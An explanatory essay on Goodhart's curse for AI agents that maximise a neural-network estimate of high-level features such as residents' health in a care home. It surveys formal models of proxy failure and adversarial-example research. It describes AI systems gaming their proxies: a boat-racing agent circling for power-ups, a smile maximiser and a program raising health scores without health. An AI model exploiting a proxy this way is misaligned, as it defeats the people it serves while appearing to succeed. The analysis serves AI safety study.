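# Goodhart's curse when the proxy is a neural network scoring high-level features of the world

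## The proxy, the true value and the open question

Goodhart's curse is the tendency of an agent that maximises an estimate of value to choose options that the estimate overrates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the safety of advanced AI, coined the term for a difficulty in building machines that pursue what people want. Designers cannot write down everything they want, so they train one system to estimate it and use another to search for the highest score. The estimate is bound to be wrong somewhere, and a thorough search tends to find the places where it is too high. The problem is worst when value depends on things like health or happiness, which nobody can define in terms of physical measurements, and when a neural network supplies the estimate.

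### A care home run by a program

Suppose a program runs a care home's evenings, setting the heating, lighting, menu, medicine rounds and seating. A state, written s, is a full description of the home, including the position of every object, the temperature in every corner, the contents of every cup and the condition of every cell in the residents' bodies. The staff want the residents to be healthy, unafraid, and in company if they like company. They care about the low-level variables in s only because they affect these outcomes. Each outcome is a high-level feature, a property of the state that depends on many low-level variables jointly.

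The true value of a state s is V(s) = v(f₁(s), f₂(s), …), where each fᵢ(s) measures how far a feature is present and v weighs the features against each other. The staff can recognise a healthy resident, but they cannot write that feature, f₁, as a rule about cells and cups. So the nurses rate thousands of recorded evenings, and engineers train a neural network on the ratings. The network's output is the proxy, U(s). The error, X(s) = U(s) − V(s), is positive wherever the proxy overestimates the true value. It includes every source of inaccuracy, from a nurse's bad guess to a kind of evening that nobody recorded. The agent is the program, which predicts the state each possible plan would lead to and carries out the plan whose state has the highest U.

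A neural network is a long formula arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple non-linear function to it, and passes the result on. The weights are among the network's parameters, which USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress, describes as learned numerical values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Training adjusts the parameters, example by example, until the outputs come close to the nurses' ratings. No one gives the network a definition of health, so any rule that fits the ratings meets the training objective.

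The training distribution consists of the evenings in the records and how often each sort occurs. It includes many quiet evenings, a few bad ones, and none that a program arranged to get a high score. U may follow V closely on new evenings of the same sorts, but the ratings don't directly constrain U on other evenings. This would matter little if the network only scored evenings as they came along, but the program chooses among all the evenings it could bring about, and the ones U scores highest need not resemble any in the records.

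### Goodhart's law, the optimizer's curse and their combination

Yudkowsky's term combines two older ideas. The first, Goodhart's law, comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For instance, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines a worse measure of productivity.

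In decision analysis, the optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimated value will probably turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). It generalises the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is likely to be one who guessed too high. The optimizer's curse doesn't require the relation between measure and goal to break down under pressure, as Goodhart's law does. Choosing the option with the highest estimate is enough to produce the bias.

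Arbital's article *Goodhart's Curse* says that neutrally optimising a proxy measure U of V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". The agent looks for very high U, which is unusually common where U diverges from V. It has no wish to cheat anyone and no interest in states where V is low. The article compares it to a genie that finds the loophole in a wish without malice. It also expects the problem to grow with the agent's power, since a more powerful agent in effect searches a larger space and can find smaller flaws. An estimate that is unbiased on nearby cases gives no protection against this.

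The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has sorted the ways in which a proxy can fail under pressure into four kinds. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set them out for a regulator who cannot observe V and therefore permits only those states in which U reaches some threshold c. Raising c is one way of increasing the optimisation pressure. In the present notation the four are:

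- Regressional: selecting for high U selects for high X as well as for high V, because either one raises U.
- Extremal: states with extreme U lie outside the region in which people observed U and V going together.
- Causal: an intervention raises U, or changes what connects it to V, so that the old relation between them no longer holds.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the fact that somebody is selecting on U.

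These kinds often occur together, and the regressional kind is present whenever the proxy is inexact. "Adversarial" has a second meaning in machine learning that is easy to confuse with Garrabrant's. There, it describes an input, found by search, that a network scores wrongly even though it does well on ordinary data. The care home's own program could find such an input just by looking for high scores, without anyone hostile being involved. In Garrabrant's scheme, that case would seem to be extremal or causal.

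### Three claims that people run together

"Optimising a proxy goes wrong" can mean at least three things:

1. U overestimates V at the state the agent chooses.
2. Maximising U gains less V than maximising V would have gained.
3. Maximising U lowers V.

Yudkowsky's definition is closest to the first of these claims, but people who worry about the curse are mostly worried about the third. The first can be true when the others are false. For example, if the network's score is five points too high in every state, the program overestimates the evening it chooses but still chooses the best one available.

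Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* supplies definitions for the other two claims and a small example adapted from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If s* is the state that maximises U and s₀ is the starting state, the "ideal proxy loss" is the shortfall against the best available state, which is the highest attainable V minus V(s*). The "actual proxy loss" is the shortfall against the status quo, V(s₀) − V(s*). The ideal loss is always at least as large as the actual loss, provided that staying at s₀ was possible. So the second claim holds whenever the third does, but it can also hold without the third.

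In the example, the world has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is the sum, V = x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone, U = x. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, which makes V about 6.64. An agent that maximises x puts all its resources into happiness, reaching x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where V is about 4.25. The ideal proxy loss is therefore about 2.4 wherever the agent started. The actual proxy loss depends on the starting state. If the agent starts at x = y = 3, where V is 6, it lowers V by about 1.75, but if it starts at x = y = 2, where V is 4, it raises V by about 0.25.

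The same numbers also distinguish the first claim from the other two. As an estimate of V, x is too low in every state that contains any beauty and exactly right in the state the agent picks. It never overestimates V, yet an agent that starts at x = y = 3 does real damage.

Neth's proxy fails because it leaves out something that matters. Neth also mentions proxies that include the right features but combine them too simply, and proxies that measure something else correlated with the goal, as a step count is with health. A network that scores features of a state could also fail even if it covers every feature the staff care about and weighs them as the staff would, because it may give health a high score in a state where nobody is healthy.

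The third claim is also ambiguous, because V can fall relative to the status quo or fall as optimisation pressure increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the second comparison to distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They test for this using the correlation between U and V among the top scorers, which is near zero in the weak case and negative in the strong one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also examine the average V of states whose U exceeds a rising threshold. In the case they call benign, the correlation among these states approaches zero while their average V keeps rising towards its maximum. They reserve "weak" for cases where the average stays below some level short of the maximum, and "strong" for cases where it falls to the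 minimum. A proxy can therefore lose nearly all of its correlation with V among the top scorers and still be well worth maximising, so the loss of correlation does not show that V has fallen.

### The open question and an answer from 2017

According to the Arbital article, nobody has yet written out the conditions for Goodhart's curse "in a convincing way". In the article's first example, two quantities are correlated and normally distributed, and selecting on one is the best way to get more of the other. In its second, a machine maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness, and the outcome is a disaster. Any statement of the conditions must imply that the curse applies to the second case but not the first. In a later comment under the article, the commenter reports having made progress with Drake Thomas, using an approach based on the distribution of X.

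An earlier comment, signed Sören Mind and dated 28 October 2017, bases its proposed answer on the features and the network that estimates them. It is a few paragraphs long and contains no attempt at a proof. Its claims are listed separately below.

1. With AI, the curse arises mostly when V rests on high-level features of the state that are not normally easy to maximise. V is then itself something like a neural network, a function that takes in the whole state and returns a number.
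2. If a neural network outputs the AI's estimate of those features, the AI can maximise the estimate by manipulating the state, which is the network's input. This is the standard problem of adversarial examples, and the conditions for the curse are generally met in settings where adversarial examples work.
3. For this to happen the input space must be high-dimensional, which is to say that the state must have a great many variables to adjust.
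4. The two-dimensional Gaussian example (the pair of normally distributed quantities) is harmless because it contains no high-level features that anyone could optimise by using the flexibility of the input.
5. The winner's curse does not need a flexible input. With many data points the noise supplies the flexibility instead, since given enough data it will take any possible value. If the feature has a bound in the real world and the noise has none, the most promising-looking data points are the ones that maximise the noise.
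6. Even where there is no measurement error, picking the best of n data points resembles an evolutionary search over inputs. The usual way to make an adversarial example is to follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change of input raises the output fastest; the winner's curse gets there by variation and selection.

In the care home, the first three claims describe a program that can adjust thousands of details of an evening and finds a combination that gives a very high health reading but leaves the residents no better off. The fifth describes a program that only has to choose among a million plans, each with a noisy score. There is a limit to how healthy a resident can be, so if the noise has no limit, the top-scoring plan probably ranks first because a chance error raised its score.

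The same comment appears under Garrabrant's earlier post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, with a note that it refers to the Gaussian example without a limit on U and V. Garrabrant's post has its own Gaussian example, in which there is such a limit and strong selection on U does lead to a poor value of V. Sören Mind also speculates there that an agent maximising a friend's utility function instead of one's own would probably do less damage than one maximising a faulty network, because friends have learned similar high-level features and differ only in how much importance they attach to each. If that is right, much of the problem would lie in getting networks to learn features as robust as the human ones.

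The comment leaves unclear whether "the curse" means overestimation at the chosen state, a shortfall against the best state, or an actual fall in V. A condition sufficient for overestimation may be far from sufficient for a fall in V.

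## Why a high-level feature is hard to raise when its estimate is not

The high-level features to which Sören Mind traces the curse are hard to raise, but this does damage only when raising the error in their estimates is an easier way to a higher score. If every other way to a high score were harder still, the program in the care home would have to make the residents healthy, however difficult that was.

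### What makes the feature expensive

A resident's health depends on many things at once, including blood pressure, fluids, sleep, the right doses of the right tablets and a floor with nothing to trip over. A good value of one variable seldom makes up for a bad value of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that health requires 100 conditions, and that each holds in 90 per cent of all possible evenings, independently of the rest. All 100 hold in 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the evenings, or about one in 38,000. A reading that depended on only five of the conditions would be high in 59 per cent of evenings, so only a tiny minority of the evenings with a high reading would be healthy.

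The program also can't change health directly. It can turn up the heating or change the menu, but each of these actions affects several variables, some of them in the wrong direction. Most features have a ceiling too, so once a resident is well, another nurse or a better mattress adds little to their health.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of the scarcity of good states precisely. The model has a finite set of N states, which people rate from 0 to 1, and the proxy may disagree with V on at most a fraction β of them. A proxy is catastrophic if unlimited optimisation pressure lowers expected V to that of the worst state, whatever the search method. When people rate no state as perfect, a single mistake is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction.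 The four settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. A proxy that scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1 leads the agent to crash the trains.

If k of the states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to underrate all of them and overrate a bad one, since otherwise the search could settle on a perfect state. Such a proxy exists exactly when β ≥ (k + 1)/N, provided that V takes at least three different values. So the more states people would be fully content with, the more error it takes for a catastrophic proxy to exist. With high-level features, k is likely to be a very small share of N. But Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they point out that this doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

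### Why the proxy looks reliable beforehand

In the nurses' records, high readings nearly always went with real health, because nobody had tried to raise the readings without improving health. Evenings varied because of a flu outbreak, a good cook or a staff shortage, which changed both the residents' health and its visible signs. Putting rouge on the residents' cheeks might also have raised the readings, but nobody had a reason to do it. A network that has learned the usual signs of health will therefore fit such records about as well as one that has learned health itself.

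People can also overlook a feature because it has never changed. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an example where true value is V = x + 2y. People have only seen y = 10 and x between 1 and 4, so they don't realise that y matters, and they adopt U = x as their proxy. Starting from x = 2, where V is 22, they raise x to 10 and V climbs to 30. But they don't know that x and y draw on the same resources, with x + y ≤ 20. Each further unit of x therefore removes a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so V falls. At x = 20, y is 0 and V is 20, lower than at the start.

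The commenter adds that the stopping point depends on how much slack there was. If the resources had been fully used from the start, the first step would have done harm. With unlimited resources, there would never be a reason to stop.

### A budget with two uses

In this constructed example, an agent switches from raising the feature to raising the error. It divides a budget B between a, spent on care, and b, spent on things that raise the reading but do not improve anyone's health and do slight harm. True value is V = √a − 0.05b and the error is X = 0.15b, so the proxy is U = V + X = √a + 0.1b. The square root gives care diminishing returns.

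The agent puts each unit of money where it raises U most. Another unit of care adds about 1/(2√a) to U, while another unit of b always adds 0.1. The agent therefore puts its money into care until a = 25, where 1/(2√a) falls to 0.1, and puts the rest into b.

| Budget B | Care a | Other b | Proxy U | True value V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
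| 50 | 25 | 25 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| 125 | 25 | 100 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

An engineer who tried the agent at every budget up to 25 would find no error. At B = 100, the formula for U is the same and the agent follows it just as closely, but it has run out of ways to raise the feature that use little of the budget. An agent that maximised V would have put its whole budget of 100 into care and reached V = 10.

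The agent switches when raising U by one more point costs more through the feature than through the error. In this example, a point costs about 2√a units of money through care, which is 2 units at a = 1 and 10 units at a = 25. Through b it always costs 10 units, so the agent switches at a = 25. The switch comes earlier if the feature costs more to raise or the error costs less. If b raised U by only 0.01 per unit, the agent would keep buying care until a = 2,500. Sören Mind's claim covers the cost of raising the feature, but the cost of raising the error depends on how the network reads the state, including whether the agent can find adversarial inputs.

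Yudkowsky's smile-maximising machine is an extreme version. Making living people truly happy would produce more smiles, though perhaps only 10⁻³⁰ of the number physically possible. Filling the available space with molecule-sized smiling faces would produce far more, and nobody would be happy. Yudkowsky takes this asymmetry, in which maximising happiness does fairly well on smiles but maximising smiles produces no happiness, as a hint about the missing condition for the curse. Informally, the condition is that the proxy U has many peaks, including one where the true value V is highest and a much higher one elsewhere.

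No one could have predicted this asymmetry from a correlation coefficient, because the correlation between smiles and happiness is the same in both directions. The asymmetry comes from different upper limits. There are only so many people, and each can smile only so much, but far more molecular faces can be made before the supply runs out.

### Proxies that leave something out

The proxy in the budget example rewards something worthless, but a proxy that rewards only good things can also do damage if it leaves out other good things. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state s by L attributes that people want, each with a lower bound. V and a function C, which measures resource use, are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The proxy U depends on fewer than L attributes and increases in each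 of those. The agent moves through feasible states until U is as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent's path settles on some state, every attribute omitted from U is at its lower bound there. If one were above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly without reducing U and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that U includes. That would raise U, so the path could not have settled.

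An attribute at its lower bound may still be tolerable, so the paper adds a condition under which V must fall. For every level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have V of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than u. This condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, for every incomplete proxy U and every level u, however low, maximising U eventually takes V down to u or below when the lower bound of any omitted attribute is low enough.

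The condition is closely related to the diminishing returns in the budget example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂V/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. Compactness follows if V and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, if ∂C/∂sᵢ never drops below some positive amount, and if each sensitivity tends to zero without ever rising as its attribute grows.

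The model's example is a system that recommends content. V is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The designers can measure the first two, so they use them as the proxy. As the system optimises, V rises for a while, levels off and then drops. The best feasible state has all four at 5, which makes V 20. If the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and engagement, and the other two cannot go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each, the other two at zero, and V at about 14.1.

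The model arguably assumes the conflict it is meant to explain. Because C increases in every attribute, no attribute can rise without another falling once resources are in full use. This excludes gains that support each other, as when better sleep improves a resident's health and mood and leaves the nurses with less to do. The model also lets the agent vary each attribute separately, subject only to the overall limit. Real actions change many attributes together, and most plans that make residents healthier probably make them less afraid too. An agent would need considerable skill to change one such feature without the other. The theorem therefore applies to features that compete, and using it in a particular case requires showing that they do.

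Neth accepts the result about omitted attributes but rejects compactness as the explanation of the harm. The condition is too weak because V falls only if the lower bounds are low enough. In the example of happiness and beauty, the agent that started at x = y = 2 ended up better off because beauty could not go below zero. The condition is also too strong, since it excludes every V that is bounded below. If we replace x + y with a function that ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1, the agent still ends in the same bad state even though compactness fails. This matters for features such as health, which plausibly have a worst possible value.

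Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state with the highest V has some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot achieve the highest V. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then end in a state worse than the starting state.

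The happiness and beauty example meets Actual Balance when it starts at x = y = 3 but not when it starts at x = y = 2, because every feasible state without beauty is worse than the first starting point but not the second. Neth's own illustration is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If its papers now have some significance, and no quantity of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance, the department will end up worse off. Under Actual Balance, V may fall from the first step or rise for a long time before it falls.

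Neth also notes that the proof about omitted attributes requires only U, not V, to increase in the features the proxy depends on. The proof therefore covers a proxy that shares no feature with V, such as U = y when people care only about x. If x and y compete for resources, the agent drives x to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated in the past. This version of the model is the closest to a network that has learned the signs of health, because the proxy omits the feature people care about.

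Including every feature would not fully solve the problem. Cross and colleagues examine proxies that increase in all the attributes V depends on but trade them off at different rates than V does. The agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling, but its position there depends on the proxy. If the attainable attribute values are bounded, some proxy of this kind pushes V down to a level η or below if and only if V is that low somewhere on the frontier. In their example, a restaurant's purchasing agent cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction and has accurate data on each, but it may still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

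### Why an imperfect proxy need not do harm

A difference between U and V does not guarantee a loss without further assumptions, such as compactness and the two balance conditions. Neth gives an example with V = x + 2y, a limit of x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy U = y. The proxy ignores x, but the state that maximises it also maximises V, because a unit of y adds twice as much to V as a unit of x.

Armstrong goes further in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, arguing that for many pairs of functions, maximising U never makes V fall. It is close to a tautology that maximising U gains less V than maximising V would, but the claim that V eventually falls is substantive. For any pair where V does eventually fall, we can define a new goal, V′ = 2U − V. Wherever U overestimates V, it underestimates V′ by the same amount. An agent that maximises U then does better and better by V′, and once V starts to fall,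 V′ grows more than twice as fast as U.

The budget example can show the whole range if U stays √a + 0.1b and the true value is √a + cb, where c is the real effect of each unit of b. The agent behaves the same way whatever c is, and the proxy equals the true value at every budget up to 25. At a budget of 100, a = 25, b = 75 and U = 12.5.

| Real effect c of a unit of b | True value at B = 100 | Best attainable | Change since B = 25 |
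|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1.25 | 10 | falls |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.05 | 8.75 | 10 | rises |
| 0.25 | 23.75 | 26 | rises faster than U |

The last row is Armstrong's V′ for the original example. The proxy overestimates true value in the first three rows, but true value falls only in the first. An engineer cannot use evidence from small budgets to determine which row applies.

Armstrong also gives a less artificial example. Someone whose real goal is everyone's total or average welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off as a proxy, scaled to match the goal in familiar circumstances. Pushing that proxy very high would raise the real goal even higher.

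Several commenters objected that V′ is contrived. If U is gross domestic product (GDP) and V is human flourishing, then V′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, a quantity nobody wants. It correlates with U because U is part of its definition. One commenter suggests that, as a general rule, a correlation in familiar conditions is no reason to expect one far outside them unless something else ties the two quantities together. A law of physics ties an object's mass to its number of protons and neutrons, so one is a good proxy for the other over a huge range, but nothing similar ties GDP to flourishing. Armstrong replies that, given U, V′ is almost as easy to define as V, and that people who expect harm with V but not with V′ must know something particular about human values, which they should be able to state.

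At least part of the answer is that when a high-level feature is already in a good state, as when a resident is well, many conditions already hold. A large change that ignores those conditions is much more likely to break one than to improve on them, so c will tend to be negative. A commenter under Armstrong's other post similarly suggests that optimising a proxy does harm when true value is already unusually high for the universe one lives in. This argument is probabilistic, and it is weaker where things are bad to begin with, because almost any attention may be an improvement for a badly neglected resident.

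In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that an agent can use the expectation that maximising its proxy will do harm. The example is a nail factory whose true goal, V, is the number of nails and whose proxy, U, is the number of straight pieces of metal. If the agent thinks U is equally likely to err in either direction, the possible errors cancel out and it has no reason to do anything but maximise U. But if it knows that maximising U would leave V lower than some default policy would, it can rule out some candidates for V, because V = U − X and so the expected error, X, must rise by more than U does. One commenter doubts that this gets the agent far, since it could avoid the policy of maximising U and find another way to get a high U score that does just as little for V.

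### Whether there is a true value to fall short of

So far V has been a definite function of the state, though unknown to the designers. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* questions this. People care about friends, trees and other people's happiness, which are latent variables that a person infers from the senses using a model of the world. They don't value the photons reaching their eyes, and their values aren't about quantum fields either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of those. Yet they want what they value to be real, not merely to believe it is, so someone who wants a stranger to be happy isn't satisfied by a forced smile.

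The inputs to V are therefore variables in a person's own model, and it is unclear how they map onto the actual world, which is what counts. Wentworth's hardest case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, no arrangement of matter corresponds to that variable. Trees are easier, because they form a pattern that an alien or an AI with a very different model would also find useful for prediction. In the notation used here, the pointers problem is that nobody has supplied the functions fᵢ(s). The nurses know what they mean by company on an ordinary evening, but their concept may not settle whether a convincing recorded voice is company for a resident with dementia.

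Wentworth also describes how an AI could go wrong by learning from people's judgements. The AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give a low rank to worlds where mass graves are in the news, but overlook killings that the pictures leave out. The AI learns that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. We can call this a mistake only if we assume there is a real value that people's estimates depart from, and that already requires some solution to the pointers problem.

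Charlie Steiner, who writes on how machines might learn human values, doubts that there is a single true V. What a person values depends on how one models the person, and people's opinions about which model is right are vague, vary with context and contradict each other. Steiner thinks that much of what is called Goodhart's law can be described without true values. For example, OpenAI once trained an agent to maximise the score in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. We can describe this failure by saying that the programmers wanted the boat to race and were wrong about what it would do.

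Steiner's doubt affects the three claims about the curse unequally. The size of an overestimate is a difference between two numbers, so it requires a V with a definite scale. A fall in value requires only an order, since Neth shows that Actual Balance depends only on how V orders the states, and that order need not rank every pair of states. Every plausible candidate for V ranks a world of living people above a world of molecular smiles, so ending up with the smiles is a loss on all of them. Where the candidates disagree, as they may about the recorded voice, there is no fact about whether the agent has done harm until someone chooses between them.

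## How a network's score rises without the feature

In the budget example, the agent stopped spending more on care once the error became a cheaper way to raise the score. When the proxy is a neural network, how easily an error can raise the score depends on how the network's output responds to its input. Sören Mind's comparison with adversarial examples is easiest to test on image classifiers, because an experimenter can set every pixel directly and anyone can check whether the picture shows a lion.

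### Gradient ascent on the input

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class it covers. A final step usually converts these numbers into confidences that add up to 100 per cent. Let x be the image and U(x) the score for "lion". Gradient ascent on the input then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on x and record U(x).
2. Calculate the gradient, a list with one entry for each input value. An entry is the rate at which the score would change if that value alone changed. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.002, its entry is 0.2. The method, backpropagation, works backwards through the layers and yields all the entries at once, for little more than the cost of running the network.
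3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to x. Every pixel moves in the direction that raises the score, and the pixels with the most effect move furthest.
4. Start again from the new image, because the slopes have changed, and stop when the score is high enough.

Gradient ascent uses the same calculation as training, but changes the image instead of the network's parameters. The procedure doesn't use the true value, so it will add a mane or a faint speckle all over the image, whichever raises the lion score fastest.

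### A small change and a free search

In most research on adversarial inputs, the attack also brings x back to within a small fixed distance of the original photograph after each step. This keeps the right answer the same. If nobody can tell an altered photograph of a truck from the original, it still shows a truck, and any increase in its "car" score is error.

A maximising agent isn't limited to small changes to real inputs. The program in the care home isn't rewarded for staying close to an evening in the records. So a network that resists small changes may still give absurd scores to inputs far from any real one.

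A free search doesn't need many variables either. Say the program controls only the thermostat. In the records, the temperature ran from 16 to 22 degrees, and residents did better in the warmer rooms. If the network continues that trend past 22 degrees, it will give 40 degrees an even higher score, and the program will turn the heating up to 40. One variable is enough, so Sören Mind's claim that the input must be high-dimensional is false in general. But having many variables can make the problem harder to notice, because the score can rise a long way while each variable stays within its usual range, and someone who checks them one by one will find nothing odd.

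### Images that fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran free searches on AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, a smaller network for handwritten digits. In one experiment, they started from the average training photograph plus a little noise and followed the gradient until AlexNet's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99 per cent. The resulting pictures were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty to the search made them more recognisable and slightly lowered the confidence.

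They also bred images without using the gradient. A program randomly mutated an image, ran the network on it, and kept it if it scored higher than the previous best for any class. In one version, the program mutated a formula that draws regular patterns, and many of the resulting images had some mark of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white, but a person who didn't know the class would not have guessed it. Many of the images repeated one element. When the experimenters removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. Yudkowsky's molecular smiles are an example of the same repetition on a larger scale.

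Nguyen and colleagues suggest that images without the feature can score highly because a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, the vast majority of which look like nothing recognizable. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that real photographs of starfish occupy. Confidence is highest far from the region's borders, and the real photographs may lie elsewhere.

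Part of the effect might arise because a classifier with 1,000 classes has to spread its confidence over them even when the image is pure static. To test this, the experimenters retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. AlexNet became much harder to fool, and the median confidence that evolved images reached fell from 88 to 12 per cent. LeNet did not improve even after 15 rounds of retraining on new fooling images.

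Some of the errors the search exploited were common to networks with the same training, and others were specific to one network. When two copies of AlexNet differed only in their random starting parameters, about 64 per cent of the images evolved on one copy got the same top label from the other, but only about 6 per cent scored 99 per cent or more on both.

### When the search produces the real thing

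Ascent sometimes produces a recognizable image instead of static. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) applies the same procedure to a network that has been adversarially trained, meaning trained on inputs altered to mislead it, together with their correct labels. Raising the score for a class produced images that resembled the class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by basing its answer on many noisy copies of the input. They note that with a standard network, the ascent generally gives a grainy version of the starting image.

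According to *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024), the gradients of a plain classifier look like meaningless noise even when the classifier is very accurate. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) reports the prevailing hypothesis that robust networks learn features closer to those of human vision. This hypothesis would fit Sören Mind's speculation that maximising a friend's utility function does less damage than maximising a faulty network.

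So a high score without the feature is not inevitable. Ascent raises whatever the network has learned to respond to, so if that is the shape of a cat, the search will produce one. But *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) points out that recognisable results don't guarantee that a network resists attack, and that the reason for the link between the two is still unclear. Also, the classifier only had to detect images that look like cats. In the care home, the residents need to be healthy, but an evening on which they only look healthy to a careful observer might score just as well.

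### Many small contributions

In a simple linear model, small changes to the inputs can have a large effect on the score when there are many inputs. The model has d independent inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score is their weighted sum, with every weight either +1/√d or −1/√d. Each input contributes 1/d to the score's variance, so the score has a variance and standard deviation of 1, however many inputs there are.

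If every input shifts by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score, each shift adds 0.05/√d, and all d together add 0.05√d. With 100 inputs the score rises by 0.5, which is well within its normal variation. With 10,000 inputs it rises by 5. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its score rises by about 19, although each value has moved by only a twentieth of its standard deviation.

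Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves by 0.05 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.05 whatever d is. An engineer who tested the network by adding noise would conclude that it was very stable.

The calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the size of the effect in real networks, because it assumes a linear network with independent inputs. Real networks are nonlinear, and their inputs are correlated. Neighbouring pixels in natural images brighten and darken together, so a real network's score may vary much more or much less over those images than it does in the model, depending on whether its weights follow those shared patterns.

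### Gradients, evolution and the best of n

The same model can be used to compare search methods. Suppose the search starts from an input with the average score of 0 and has to raise the score by as much as the shift of 0.05 does. One gradient calculation gives the right direction for every input.

Evolutionary search doesn't need the gradient. The simplest version picks one coordinate of the input at random, moves it up or down by 0.05, and keeps the change if the score rises. Half of the trials succeed, and each success adds 0.05/√d to the score, so the search needs about 2d trials. Best-of-n draws n complete inputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If the inputs are normally distributed, the expected number of draws needed to reach the target is the reciprocal of the probability that a normal variable exceeds the target.

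| Inputs d | Gain in score | Gradient calculations | Evolution, trials | Best-of-n, draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 20,000 | 3.5 million |
| 150,528 | 19.4 | 1 | 300,000 | about 10⁸³ |

Sören Mind is right that best-of-n and evolution both work by variation and selection, and that neither needs access to the inside of the network. But evolution builds on its earlier successes, whereas best-of-n starts afresh with every draw, so best-of-n is quicker for small gains and impractical for large ones. The two methods also produce different kinds of winners. If best-of-n draws from ordinary evenings, the winner is still an ordinary evening, and the network's score for it is about as reliable as usual, apart from the bias that comes from selecting on a noisy estimate.

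In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, evolution's success depended heavily on the kind of mutation it used. When it mutated the pixels of AlexNet's input images one by one, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only about 22 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99 per cent or more. When it mutated formulas that draw patterns, the median was 88 per cent after 5,000 generations. On LeNet, which takes images with far fewer pixels, even pixel-by-pixel mutation reached 99.99 per cent within 50 generations. The three searches also produced visibly different kinds of image. Every method found some high-scoring images without the feature, but an unsuitable method could miss most of them.

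### Measuring the effect of dimension

Comparing a network for small images with one for large images usually means comparing different tasks as well. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, avoided this by shrinking the same pictures to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. Their three datasets contain pictures of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, pictures of 30 kinds of dish (Food-30), and pictures made by ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task is to name the generator. For each dataset and size, they trained four types of network, once with no defence and once with each of three defences, making 192 networks in total.

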